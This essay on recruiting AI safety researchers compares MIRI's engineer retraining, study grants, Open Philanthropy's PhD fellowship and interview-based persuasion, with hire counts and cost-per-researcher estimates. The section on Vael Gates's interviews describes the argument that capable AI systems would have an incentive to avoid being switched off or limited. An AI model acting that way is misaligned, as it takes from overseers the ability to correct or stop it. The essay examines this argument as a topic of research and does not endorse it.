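In November 2018, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, a reader found only two new engineers on the staff page and asked what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired around five and would announce some of them within weeks, so he had been wrong by a factor of two. Five out of ten isn't a success rate for candidates, because ten was the number of hires he expected, not the number of people MIRI considered.

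Shlegeris's explanation is more useful than the ratio. After he started recruiting in late 2017, he came to think MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability. Its engineers worked on very abstract problems and used many advanced features of the programming language Haskell. Those features help programmers who understand them and slow down those who don't, so he thought a small difference in competence produced a large difference in output. MIRI also had little management, and its engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. Shlegeris had also begun to favour internships and trials before permanent offers, which delayed some hires.

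This shows that an employer can change a programme's success rate without any change in the training. Shlegeris thought that with more managers, MIRI might be able to hire engineers who were very good in many ways but not in the specific ways it required. An engineer it turned down might have done well in a team that assigned tasks and checked the results. MIRI was hiring for skills other than machine learning, so none of this shows that machine learning is hard to learn.

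### Study grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from effective altruists, also paid individuals to study. Its report *November 2018* (2018) lists no such grants, though it includes $21,000 for a summer school on AI safety. The next report, *April 2019* (2019), includes $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to learn current AI methods before starting a machine learning PhD. Lummis planned to read the standard textbooks and write the main deep reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, much as Daniel Ziegler had done. Lummis also planned to join David Krueger's AI safety reading group in Montreal and build a public index of safety papers.

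Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended this grant, felt less confident about it than about any of his other recommendations that round. He didn't know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the generally positive reviews Lummis had received. The grant's small size made Habryka more comfortable with this. He also worried that a conventional academic path would push people straight into making AI more capable, and he wanted those already interested in safety to have time to think about it first, which was a reason for funding study that MIRI's programme didn't emphasise.

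*August 2019* (2019) lists two more of the fund's grants of this kind. Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year on programming, theoretical neuroscience, game theory and other skills, and might also work as an unpaid assistant to someone busy in effective altruism. Alex Zhu, who recommended the grant, disclosed that Lynn was living with him, and Habryka added a second opinion. Joar Skalse received $10,000 to learn machine learning in order to do productive safety research "sooner than otherwise". A larger grant of $75,080 went to Jess Whittlestone, who planned to learn technical machine learning alongside research on AI policy.

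Skalse's wording suggests that if a grant brings someone into the field a year early, it should be credited with a year of work rather than a whole career. Lynn's grant would be much harder to judge, because someone who spends a year improving several skills could succeed in many ways, most of which have little to do with neural networks.

None of the three study grants has a public rating. Sempere's evaluation covered only the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which didn't include the grants to Lynn and Skalse. Lummis's grant was in one of those rounds, but Sempere published only two of his individual assessments because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken reasonable risks.

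His totals cover a wide range of projects, including forecasting platforms, workshops and unrestricted donations to organisations. He rated six of the 23 grants more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three as falling short of what he thought the fund had hoped for, and three as unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other six. He left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

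Even these totals produce quite different success rates. Counting only the grants that beat expectations gives 26%, and adding those that met them gives 48%. Leaving out the six grants Sempere knew little about raises that to 65%, or 11 of 17. He spoke of a success rate of 30% to 40%, which disappointed him a little, though he thought it could mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

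He deliberately kept the evaluation quick, briefly searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee. When he followed up on some who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Searches like these are especially likely to miss the results of study grants, because somebody who spends six months learning to train neural networks may have nothing to put online.

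A grant can also be rated more successful than expected without evidence that it produced researchers. One of the two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that its value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, but he couldn't tell whether they had.

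Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. If this pattern is real, it is discouraging for study grants, which pay people to learn something new. It would also favour candidates like Ziegler, who had shown what they could do before anyone paid them.

AI Safety Camp, where beginners work on research projects in teams, applied for $41,000 in the August round and planned to take 25 to 30 people at its next camp. In the application, the organisers credited earlier camps with two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts, and said that several people had entered the field faster. They did not say how many earlier participants had produced nothing or left the field, and they acknowledged that it was difficult to know what would have happened without the camp.

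### What the 2018 AI Fellows did later

Among efforts to persuade machine learning researchers, the nearest equivalent to MIRI's two finishers is the first class of seven students in Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. Their later work gives some idea of whether they became safety researchers, if there is a clear rule for who counts as one.

A reasonable rule is that a fellow counts if their main later research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. A stricter rule would also require some sign that concern about catastrophic risk motivated them. The pages of fellows, their employers and their funders are better evidence of whether a fellow meets the first rule than of whether they meet the second.

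Aditi Raghunathan meets the first rule. She became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and works on making machine learning reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Community Perspective*, a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder of AI research, lists her project under AI safety and security. The failures she mentions there are everyday ones, such as a self-driving car mishandling unexpected roadworks or a medical system failing to cope with new equipment. *Aditi Raghunathan*, her biography on the site of the machine learning conference ICLR, acknowledges support for her group from Open Philanthropy, but also from Apple and Google, which have commercial reasons to want reliable models. She may well care about catastrophic risk, but neither page shows that she does.

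Ruth Fong also meets the first rule, though less clearly. She won one of Open Philanthropy's alignment grants in 2022, so she presumably made the connection to catastrophic risk, at least on paper.

Felix Berkenkamp is the most doubtful case. His profile in Bosch's *Our People* lists safe exploration in reinforcement learning, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated with a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. But a company that makes machines needs safe exploration whether or not its employees worry about superintelligence.

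Chris Maddison doesn't meet the rule. On his page, he describes research into how the structure of real-world data affects which capabilities emerge in AI systems. He wants to build systems that learn from less data and use them in medicine and biology. Safety researchers might find some of this useful, but safety isn't his stated aim.

By this count, two fellows qualify, one is doubtful and one does not qualify. Noam Brown, Jon Gauthier and Michael Janner are still unclassified, so the total could be anywhere from two to six out of seven. A funder could defend a success rate of 29% or 86% without misdescribing anyone's work.

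Comparing what the four did before and after the fellowship is more informative. Raghunathan, Fong and Berkenkamp were already working on reliability, interpretability and safe robots when they were chosen, and none of the four clearly moved into safety from another subject. The fellowship may still have helped by giving them more freedom to stay with a subject they might have left, or by influencing which problems they chose within it. But counting three safety researchers at the end and crediting the fellowship with all of them would ignore their earlier work.

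### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates tested persuasion more directly by interviewing 97 researchers about the future of AI in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through lists of people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and five through informal recommendations. Gates presented two arguments for concern. One was that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, because that would stop them from reaching their goals.

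Researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Fifty-five called the argument about switching off valid at some point in the conversation, 36 didn't, and six gave no usable answer. The most common objections were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that people would oversee the system.

In late July Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it led them to do anything new at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes to the first question and 12 to the second. Since 95% replied, the people who didn't can't have distorted these figures much. With a uniform prior, 12 out of 82 gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 24%, far narrower than the range for MIRI's safety jobs.

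But the interviewees were a highly self-selected group. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded to the invitation, and thought that those who did were friendly, had time, and wanted to talk, help or earn the money offered. At that rate, it would have taken more than 1,800 invitations to get 92 interviews, and the twelve people who did something new would be less than 1% of those invited. Both 15% and 1% are valid figures, but a recruiter who planned to email a thousand professors should expect a rate closer to 1%.

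The figure for people who changed their minds on the spot is less reliable. Of the 58 researchers with an answer on record, 24 (41%) said yes. Gates pointed out that this was too high, because the question tended to be skipped with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. Still, researchers who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and none of those who said they had not changed their minds later reported a new action at work.

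Researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely than those who accepted it to report a lasting effect on their beliefs, so a lasting effect didn't necessarily mean agreement. They may just have found the discussion interesting. The two groups were about equally interested in doing alignment research. Among the 50 researchers with answers to both questions, about 31% of those who rejected the argument were interested, compared with about 32% of those who accepted it (the 32% includes a few already doing such research).

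Thirteen researchers expressed interest in alignment research, with some reservation. Almost all wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or incentives. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer concrete problems close to a researcher's existing work, since few people were considering a complete change of direction. That supports the approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it also shows why researchers could so easily relabel their existing work as safety research.

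None of those 13 later reported doing anything new at work. All 12 people who did had either said no to alignment research or had no recorded answer. Chance could explain this pattern, because only about three of the interested researchers would have acted if they had done so as often as those who said no. The pattern is still a reason not to count an interested researcher as a recruit. The 15% isn't a rate of conversion to AI safety either, since "a new action at work" could be anything from a conversation with a colleague to a new research programme.

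### Why recent fellowships report higher rates

Clay's 80% looks far higher than any rate from the late 2010s. Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and programmes in AI governance and journalism. Some of the people were still on a fellowship. He extracted the data with AI tools and decided who worked in AI safety using his own judgement, without a formal definition. He described the result as a rough indication, and two readers commented that they were surprised it was so high.

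Clay could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left for another field may have had less reason to mention it. If, for example, his profiles covered two-thirds of all alumni, and we make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that nobody in the missing third stayed in safety, the true rate would be 53%.

Some of those who stayed hadn't found a permanent job. In Clay's data, 72 of 647 people, or 11%, did another fellowship afterwards. Of the 36 people in the MATS extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. But a third of the group were doing independent research, which may depend on another grant. MATS also reported that 75% had published their results, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

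Selection is a bigger problem, because a fellowship chooses applicants who seem likely to work on AI safety and then counts how many do. Suppose that 80 out of 100 fellows work on safety afterwards, but that 65 of them would have done so anyway. The fellowship has added 15 people, so its counterfactual share is 15/80, or 19%. If it got better at selecting people who were already committed, its success rate would rise even though it would add fewer people.

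Clay made no claim about this and was looking for someone to help him work it out. One could compare the last few applicants a fellowship accepted with the first few it rejected, since the two groups should be very similar. A selective programme would need several years of applicants to get a useful answer, and MIRI could not have made the comparison because it had only three recipients and no formal applications.

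The job market had also changed, because people who finished MIRI's training were looking for work when the main technical safety groups had only recently grown beyond a dozen people, whereas later fellows could apply to many more organisations. Equally good training could therefore produce a success rate of 50% in 2019 and 80% in the mid-2020s.

### What it cost to add one researcher

A funder choosing between the routes needs to know the cost of each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field:

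cost per added researcher = c / (s × w × k)

Here c is the cost per candidate, s is the chance that a candidate reaches the necessary skill, w is the chance that a skilled candidate then works on safety, and k is the counterfactual share. MIRI's $150,000 grant had three known recipients, who therefore cost at most $50,000 each on average. The seven AI Fellows cost about $178,000 each. Most of the other inputs are guesses.

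| Input | MIRI retraining | 2018 AI Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per candidate (c) | $50,000 at most | $178,000 |
| Chance of reaching the skill (s) | 0.75, the average estimate after 2 successes out of 2 with a uniform prior | 1, assumed |
| Chance of then working on safety (w) | 0.5, from 1 out of 2 | 0.5, assumed |
| Counterfactual share (k) | 0.5, assumed | 0.5, assumed |
| Cost per added researcher | $267,000 | $712,000 |

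On these numbers, the fellowship costs about 2.7 times as much per added researcher as retraining. But the uncertainty in w alone is large enough to reverse this. If w is 0.91, the top of the range from MIRI's two finishers, retraining costs about $147,000 per added researcher. If w is 0.09, the bottom of the range, it costs almost $1.5 million, twice the estimate for the fellowship.

The counterfactual share could also change the ranking. MIRI's recipients were already worried about AI risk and in touch with its recruiter, so they may well have entered the field anyway. If only 20% of those who entered needed the stipend to do so, the cost of retraining rises to $667,000, nearly the same as the fellowship's. The fellowship's share could easily be below one half too, because three of its fellows were already working on related subjects.

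Retraining would compare better if grants were smaller. With grants of $10,000, the amount the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lummis and Skalse, the same assumptions give a cost of $53,000 per added researcher. This is probably too optimistic, because someone paying rent may not be able to study for long enough on $10,000. None of these figures include the time Shlegeris spent recruiting or the time Open Philanthropy's staff spent reading more than 180 applications.

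The formula also gives every researcher equal value, though MIRI's programme mainly trained engineers and the fellowship supported people learning to lead research. If an added fellow produces three times as much useful safety research as an added engineer, the fellowship costs $237,000 for the same output as one added engineer, making it the cheaper programme. The break-even ratio is about 2.7. That isn't unreasonable for someone who can choose a good research direction, but an engineer who makes a strong team faster could be worth just as much.

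Gates's interviews offer a little evidence that persuasion can also work on stronger researchers. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments about AI risk. The correlation was modest, about 0.37 in magnitude across 67 people, and the analysis tested many others. Accepting the arguments also falls far short of changing one's research.

PhD students can also do useful work while a funder pays for their training, whereas someone spending a few months replicating papers is much less likely to produce anything new. Alex Turner was a third-year computer science student when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019 to spend more time on alignment. He had already developed a new way to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings and was collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka doubted that this line of work would solve the central problems,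 but he recommended the grant because he admired how Turner approached them and because other researchers he trusted were excited by the results.

One way to account for the PhD research is to subtract its value from the cost of the fellowship. Suppose that each fellow, on average, does safety research worth $120,000 to the funder that they would not have done otherwise. The net cost is then $58,000 per fellow, or $232,000 per added researcher. This is less than the estimate for retraining, as it would be whenever the research is worth more than about $111,000 per fellow. If the fellows would have done the same research on another scholarship, there is nothing to subtract, and the cost remains $712,000 per added researcher.

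## Why the strategies diverged

MIRI and Open Philanthropy wanted different kinds of researchers, so better figures on the cost of each added researcher probably wouldn't have led them to recruit in the same way. MIRI wanted people who shared its view of the danger and would work on problems that most of the machine learning field ignored. Daniel Dewey at Open Philanthropy wanted people whom the field would recognise as good researchers. Several separate disagreements led to this difference, and people who agreed on one often disagreed on another.

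### Whether concern or skill was harder to supply

MIRI seems to have found the right kind of concern rarer than technical ability. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI, said it wanted to hire people who naturally think in mathematics or code, take the problem seriously, and program at the level of a very good Google engineer. They didn't need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. But he warned that many people who came across MIRI's outlook found it weird or silly and never changed their minds, and that others accepted it only after months or years. If the outlook takes a year to absorb and the main algorithms take 200 hours to learn, it makes sense to pick people who already have the outlook and teach them the algorithms.

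In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) favoured persuading academics only where a field already had the necessary skills. He thought academic machine learning did, but he said Open Philanthropy didn't know how to recruit people for AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should act as AI becomes very powerful. That work called for knowledge of geopolitics, history and machine learning, and he knew of no academic field whose members had all three.

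These views conflict less than they appear to, because MIRI and Dewey needed different mixes of concern about AI risk and machine learning expertise. MIRI needed recruits who would stay with unfashionable problems for years, and programmers could do much of the work. Dewey needed professors who could supervise students, and he could start with one who only agreed that a project was worth doing. A strong programmer can learn to build a deep Q-network in weeks, but becoming a professor takes years. Interesting a researcher in side effects may take an afternoon, but persuading one to focus on catastrophic risk can take much longer. Bengio heard the case for years before he reorganised his work around it.

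Students may have been the easiest people to persuade about AI risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy had found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, which probably inflated these figures. The survey also did not cover students who heard the same arguments and were not persuaded.

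### What the research required

MIRI's research helps explain its hiring statement. Until then, MIRI had known how to speed up its work only by adding what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician. By 2018 it had a second line of work, in which engineers built software to test the researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Soares expected powerful systems built on existing principles to remain too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress on their robustness. Someone with years of experience training neural networks was therefore an expert in a method MIRI hoped to replace.

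Soares called the goal "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too, but later mathematicians worked out better concepts that students can now simply learn. Soares thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimisation", and that they couldn't aim a very powerful system precisely while they were confused about what aiming meant.

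The relaxed requirements didn't apply to all of MIRI's jobs. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) said it was hiring for agent foundations much more slowly, and generally from people it had got to know through online forums, visits and its summer programme.

Dewey had written a long critique of agent foundations in 2017, before Soares published his account of the newer work. He concentrated on what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. As he understood it, MIRI's case went roughly like this:

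- Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
- Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes.
- Even minor mistakes could give the system catastrophically wrong goals.
- Researchers should therefore work out such an account first.

Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. He mainly doubted that anyone could apply the finished theory to a real system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He knew of no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped people predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20%, assuming researchers did little other safety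 work. He thought it more promising to use human examples and feedback to teach systems how to reason. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, and this possibility lowered his estimate to about 10%.

He also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks. He argued that MIRI's theory was a poor way to do this because it attracted few machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers. It tentatively concluded from their reviews and its own advisers' that the work had little potential compared with other safety research.

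A funder that judges research partly by whether machine learning researchers like it, and then recruits machine learning researchers to do it, will tend to confirm its first judgement. One reader complained that Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on MIRI all had machine learning backgrounds or favoured that approach. Another replied that one of them, Paul Christiano, had begun with MIRI's approach and moved away from it, so he at least knew it well. Dewey gave the best counterexample to judging research by its popularity among specialists. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He could rely on philosophers who had seriously evaluated that work, but he had no similar evaluations of MIRI's other research.

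Soares answered that he didn't expect powerful AI to need flawless code, but that some early choices are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemingly small choice was still causing security holes decades later. Soares also pointed out that machine learning researchers make heavy use of Bayesian probability, which is basic theory too. This is a good answer to the claim that theory of this kind never helps, but it does little to show that MIRI's theory would arrive in time, or that more than a few people were suited to producing it.

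Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a more modest reason to keep funding MIRI's work. According to a passage quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work*, she thought it valuable because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That reason supports a small programme for people with unusual skills, but gives little guidance on where the next hundred recruits should come from. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still ranked the approach among the field's most controversial and ambitious.

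Dario Amodei disagreed with Soares about whether present systems were worth studying. A blogger's summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), describes his view as of July 2017. He said that an intelligent system makes predictions, acts on them, and has goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because in problems such as winning at Go the goal is easy to state. He worried that very capable systems might arrive while people were still beginners at specifying complicated goals. He proposed practising now, on problems whose solutions would be useful even to people with no interest in long-term safety. Researchers could then find out quickly whether their ideas worked, and proceed as in any other area of machine learning.

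The blogger asked why altruists should pay for research that industry also wanted. Amodei answered that most of the benefit would come in the long run, so companies would underinvest. He added that there were many more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on what researchers found interesting. This is one of the better arguments for persuading machine learning researchers, because changing one researcher's interests would change which research got done. But Amodei's team also hired Daniel Ziegler after six weeks of study. Amodei's view required people who could do machine learning, whether they had learned it before or after they became worried. It also fits Rohin Shah's suspicion that people chose an approach because they thought it would do good, and picked up the training afterwards.

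### Whether outsiders brought legitimacy or diluted the field

PabloAMC (2022) argued in *The role of academia in AI Safety* that the field needed academics, partly because the public relies on academia to tell knowledge from quackery and partly because peer review would force people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. PabloAMC, who had felt manipulated when first hearing the argument about existential risk, wanted less emphasis on it and also suspected that vague problems were keeping excellent researchers away.

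Simon Skade, a commenter, replied that the incentives were wrong. Academics have to publish, he said, so they choose problems they can demonstrate on current systems, or subproblems they can solve quickly, instead of the central difficulty. He thought academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but people needed a solution in ten. Lukas Gloor added that if recruiters simplified the problems too much, they would mislead newcomers into thinking alignment was easier than it was. PabloAMC answered that MIRI simplified problems too. It had described the problem of getting a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, which avoids the question of what people value. That is a fair point, though MIRI chose the example to show how much remained unsolved even without that question.

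Jaime Sevilla suggested that people in effective altruism and on LessWrong define the problems and academics solve them. Steven Byrnes doubted that academics were better at solving well-defined problems, noting that much of the progress in understanding how neural networks work internally had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla countered that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Both had good examples, which suggests that neither setting has a general advantage.

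Byrnes drew the more useful distinction for a funder, between particular projects and endowed professorships. He was happy to judge a project by Stuart Russell or Jacob Steinhardt on its merits. But if a donor endowed a professorship in AI safety, he expected the university to spend the money on what its professors were doing anyway and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release. He therefore preferred to fund people and projects that the funder could assess individually. Dewey was already working in much the same way in 2017.

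Eliezer Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI published on its site, he claimed that nobody could pay eminent people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argued that these people had proved themselves in fields where good results can quickly be told from bad, and might do worse in a field without such feedback. They had also chosen work that made their talent visible to others, even if the world needed it elsewhere, and they probably lacked a rare ability to notice fatal problems without being prompted. He thought neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad, and that spending a billion dollars this way would produce mostly noise.

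His argument doesn't favour the retraining route, although he co-founded the organisation that ran it. He had little hope for people who noticed the danger only after someone else persuaded them, which describes most of those who came in through effective altruism, including Ziegler. His argument also counts against MIRI's own grantees if the aim was to find people who could set the direction of research. He conceded that very able people had better odds than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read. Dewey wanted similar students for the AI fellowship.

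Yudkowsky preferred a credible promise to pay large sums for good work once it was finished, which would avoid betting on reputations. But whoever awarded the money would still have to recognise good work, and he had just said that funders couldn't do that without his help.

Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that many projects missed the key difficulties, because people drifted towards whatever was most tractable and often cared little about the long-term future. He disagreed that this made broad recruitment hopeless. He argued that researchers could learn a lot from experiments on small-scale versions of alignment failures, and that society had put very little effort into the problem. He thought MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely, so its lack of progress was weak evidence that alignment was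 intractable. He also thought Yudkowsky had no special expertise in how research progresses.

If Christiano is right, ordinary competent researchers can make progress together even when few of them could have identified the problem alone, and this is how most sciences work. Yudkowsky would answer that in most sciences, researchers can discover their mistakes without disaster. Christiano partly agreed. He expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

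Soares was less critical of persuasion. He thought machine learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only after its advocates made their arguments coherent, and that evangelism in 1998 would have achieved little. He wrote that scientists could smell nonsense and had been right to smell it in the earlier arguments. On this account, MIRI's conceptual work had helped make it possible to persuade researchers. That is plausible for the 2010s, since Bostrom's book drew on ideas that MIRI had helped develop, but it doesn't show that outreach in 2018 had to wait for more conceptual work.

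### What short timelines implied

Dewey and Soares both took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, and each used it to support his own way of recruiting. Dewey asked whether each grant would be useful if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years. Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and that the speed of recent progress alarmed many of his colleagues.

A short deadline clearly favours a few months of retraining over starting a PhD. Suppose powerful AI arrives in T years. Someone who retrains for half a year then has T − 0.5 years in which to work on safety. Someone who starts with a six-year PhD, and contributes nothing along the way, has T − 6. The PhD pays off only if a year of the resulting researcher's work is worth more than

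(T − 0.5) / (T − 6)

years of the engineer's. With 20 years left, the researcher has to be about 1.4 times as productive, which seems easy. With 10 years left the figure is 2.4, and with 7 years it is 6.5. These numbers are unfair to the PhD, because students can do useful safety research before they graduate, but they show how quickly the case for long training weakens as the deadline gets closer.

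The conversion route avoids this problem because its recruits already have most of the training, which was one of Dewey's reasons for funding PhD students. They could start on a safety problem the week after agreeing to, while an engineer was still learning to debug a reinforcement learning system. But persuading them could be slow. Few of the researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed reported doing anything new at work within six months, and Bengio took far longer. So conversion is faster if the researcher is nearly convinced, but retraining someone already worried about AI risk is probably faster than waiting for a sceptic.

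The deadline also affects which research is worth doing. Dewey reasoned that if advanced AI arrived soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, and MIRI's theory would be less likely to apply. Amodei thought the danger was greatest if existing methods needed only extensions and much more computing power, because there would be less time to catch up on specifying goals. For both of them, short timelines made machine learning skills more valuable. Soares drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because he didn't expect anyone to be able to align systems built by such opaque methods. If he was right, training more researchers in those methods would not have helped much. They disagreed about whether people could make neural networks understandable and reliable enough, and in 2018 nobody had shown it either way.

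### Whether worried people should join the machine learning field

Some people who were worried about AI risk avoided studying machine learning because they didn't want to speed it up. This concern was part of why Krakovna chose a PhD in statistics over computer science. She partly regretted the choice, and by 2016 she was telling others not to make the same mistake. She argued that the field was so large that one more person would barely speed it up, while the safety side had so few experts that one more could matter a great deal.

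To use invented numbers, one more average researcher adds 0.01% to the effort of a field of 10,000, but about 8% to that of a safety field of twelve. The comparison is weaker for an exceptional person, whose ideas might speed up AI more than an average researcher's. It also assumes that the worried recruit ends up doing safety research. If she spends her whole career making AI more capable, her influence on colleagues is the only remaining justification for the choice.

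Krakovna thought influence within the field would be valuable. A common argument against taking long-term safety seriously was that too few AI experts were worried. She believed that more of them were worried than said so, because they feared for their reputations, and that as more spoke up, the next person would risk less by doing so. People in the field would also understand current systems better, and new grants were making it possible to do a PhD on safety itself. David Krueger's efforts to interest Bengio are a good example of this kind of influence, though they also show how slowly it could work.

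In 2018 Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, objected to this kind of advice in an email that its recipient posted as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. He mainly feared that people worried about AI risk would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their ordinary work was relevant to safety. Companies would fill up with people who seemed to care, and everyone would feel safer although nobody was doing the necessary research. This concerned him more than the possibility that worried people would speed up AI or get discouraged.

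Critch compared them to ecologists who worry about climate change and study the roots of some arbitrary tree. When asked how this will help, they say it might bear on something that might bear on the climate. He contrasted these ecologists with scientists who had estimated their chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He objected only to counting the study of roots as climate work.

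Critch made an exception for people who were still learning. He advised them to get into a good graduate school for AI and study whatever would help them personally understand safety, without claiming that their early results contributed to it, and to turn to contributions once they were ready. He also said he was criticising only the general advice to be near the technology, and didn't want to discourage any worried individual from a career in AI research. So Krakovna and Critch would have given a worried undergraduate much the same advice about graduate school, but they differed about researchers who had finished training and stayed in capabilities work to be a good influence.

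A reader of Critch's email questioned whether safety and capabilities work can be separated at all. Machine learning systems that need fewer examples would be better at almost everything, which makes data efficiency look like capabilities research. But people could also teach their values to such systems more easily, so developers would have less reason to cut corners. Critch's test still applies here, since he would ask the researcher to explain how the result was likely to help. The reader had such an explanation, but someone who is rationalising can often produce one too.

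### Whether the two routes competed

Open Philanthropy funded both approaches. In 2018 it paid for MIRI's programme to retrain people who were already worried about AI risk, and for the first class of its own PhD fellowship, part of its effort to persuade academics. Open Philanthropy's page about the retraining grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists Claire Zabel as the grant investigator, the member of staff who examined the proposal. The fellowship was Dewey's project. Because different people looked after the two efforts, Open Philanthropy may have had less occasion to compare them, and it doesn't seem to have done so publicly.

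Open Philanthropy had also given MIRI $500,000 for its general work in 2016 "despite strong reservations" about the research, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). It held back from giving more partly because a larger grant might have looked like an endorsement. The renewal in October 2017 was 7.5 times as large. Dewey was the investigator on a $100,000 grant that Open Philanthropy paid through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate research group. He was unenthusiastic about expanding agent foundations, but wanted to fund some of it in case he was wrong.

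MIRI also mixed the two strategies. Its retraining grantees replicated papers in deep reinforcement learning. MIRI's own engineering jobs required no machine learning, so the programme was more obviously useful to other employers. Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Russell's centre to readers who wanted to work on AI risk. MIRI's invitation-only workshops were also meant to get capable computer scientists thinking about AI risk, whether or not MIRI hired them. This was close to persuading machine learning researchers, except that most of the guests were programmers.

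Some donors moved between the approaches as circumstances changed. One donor, who wrote *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* in 2016, had earlier thought that building a field with ties to mainstream AI research was more urgent than funding MIRI's abstract work. By 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first large grants had appeared, so others were building that field. The donor's view of the value of academics had not changed, but MIRI now looked like a better use of the money.

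The two routes don't seem to have competed much for money. The retraining grant was about an eighth of the estimated cost of the first fellowship class, and Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff had time to spend. Dewey noted in 2017 that MIRI could expand if it had more funds, whereas most other technical safety grants also took a lot of staff time. A grant to MIRI therefore used little staff time, which was scarcer than money. MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018, and some of the unexpected donations behind the increase went into wider recruiting.

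The two strategies competed for the attention of a few people. Amodei and Christiano, for example, both advised Open Philanthropy and also guided newcomers such as Ziegler. Assessing academics' proposals left them less time for new engineers. PhD students needed less of their time because professors already supervised them, though those professors often knew little about safety. A comparison of grant sizes would miss this advantage of persuading machine learning researchers.

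### Mid-career recruits in 2026

Both funding and the supply of junior people have grown since then. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which recruits and trains people mostly for work on AI risk, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about a thousand times the MIRI retraining grant. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even if some people complete more than one, that is probably more than the roughly 1,100 people the whole field was estimated to employ in 2025.

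In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. These organisations couldn't train many juniors, so they looked for recruits who could already work independently. At the leading AI companies, putting safety research into products required senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. Experienced engineers were also better at using AI coding tools, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. MATS presented these findings as impressions from interviews, unsupported by measurements.

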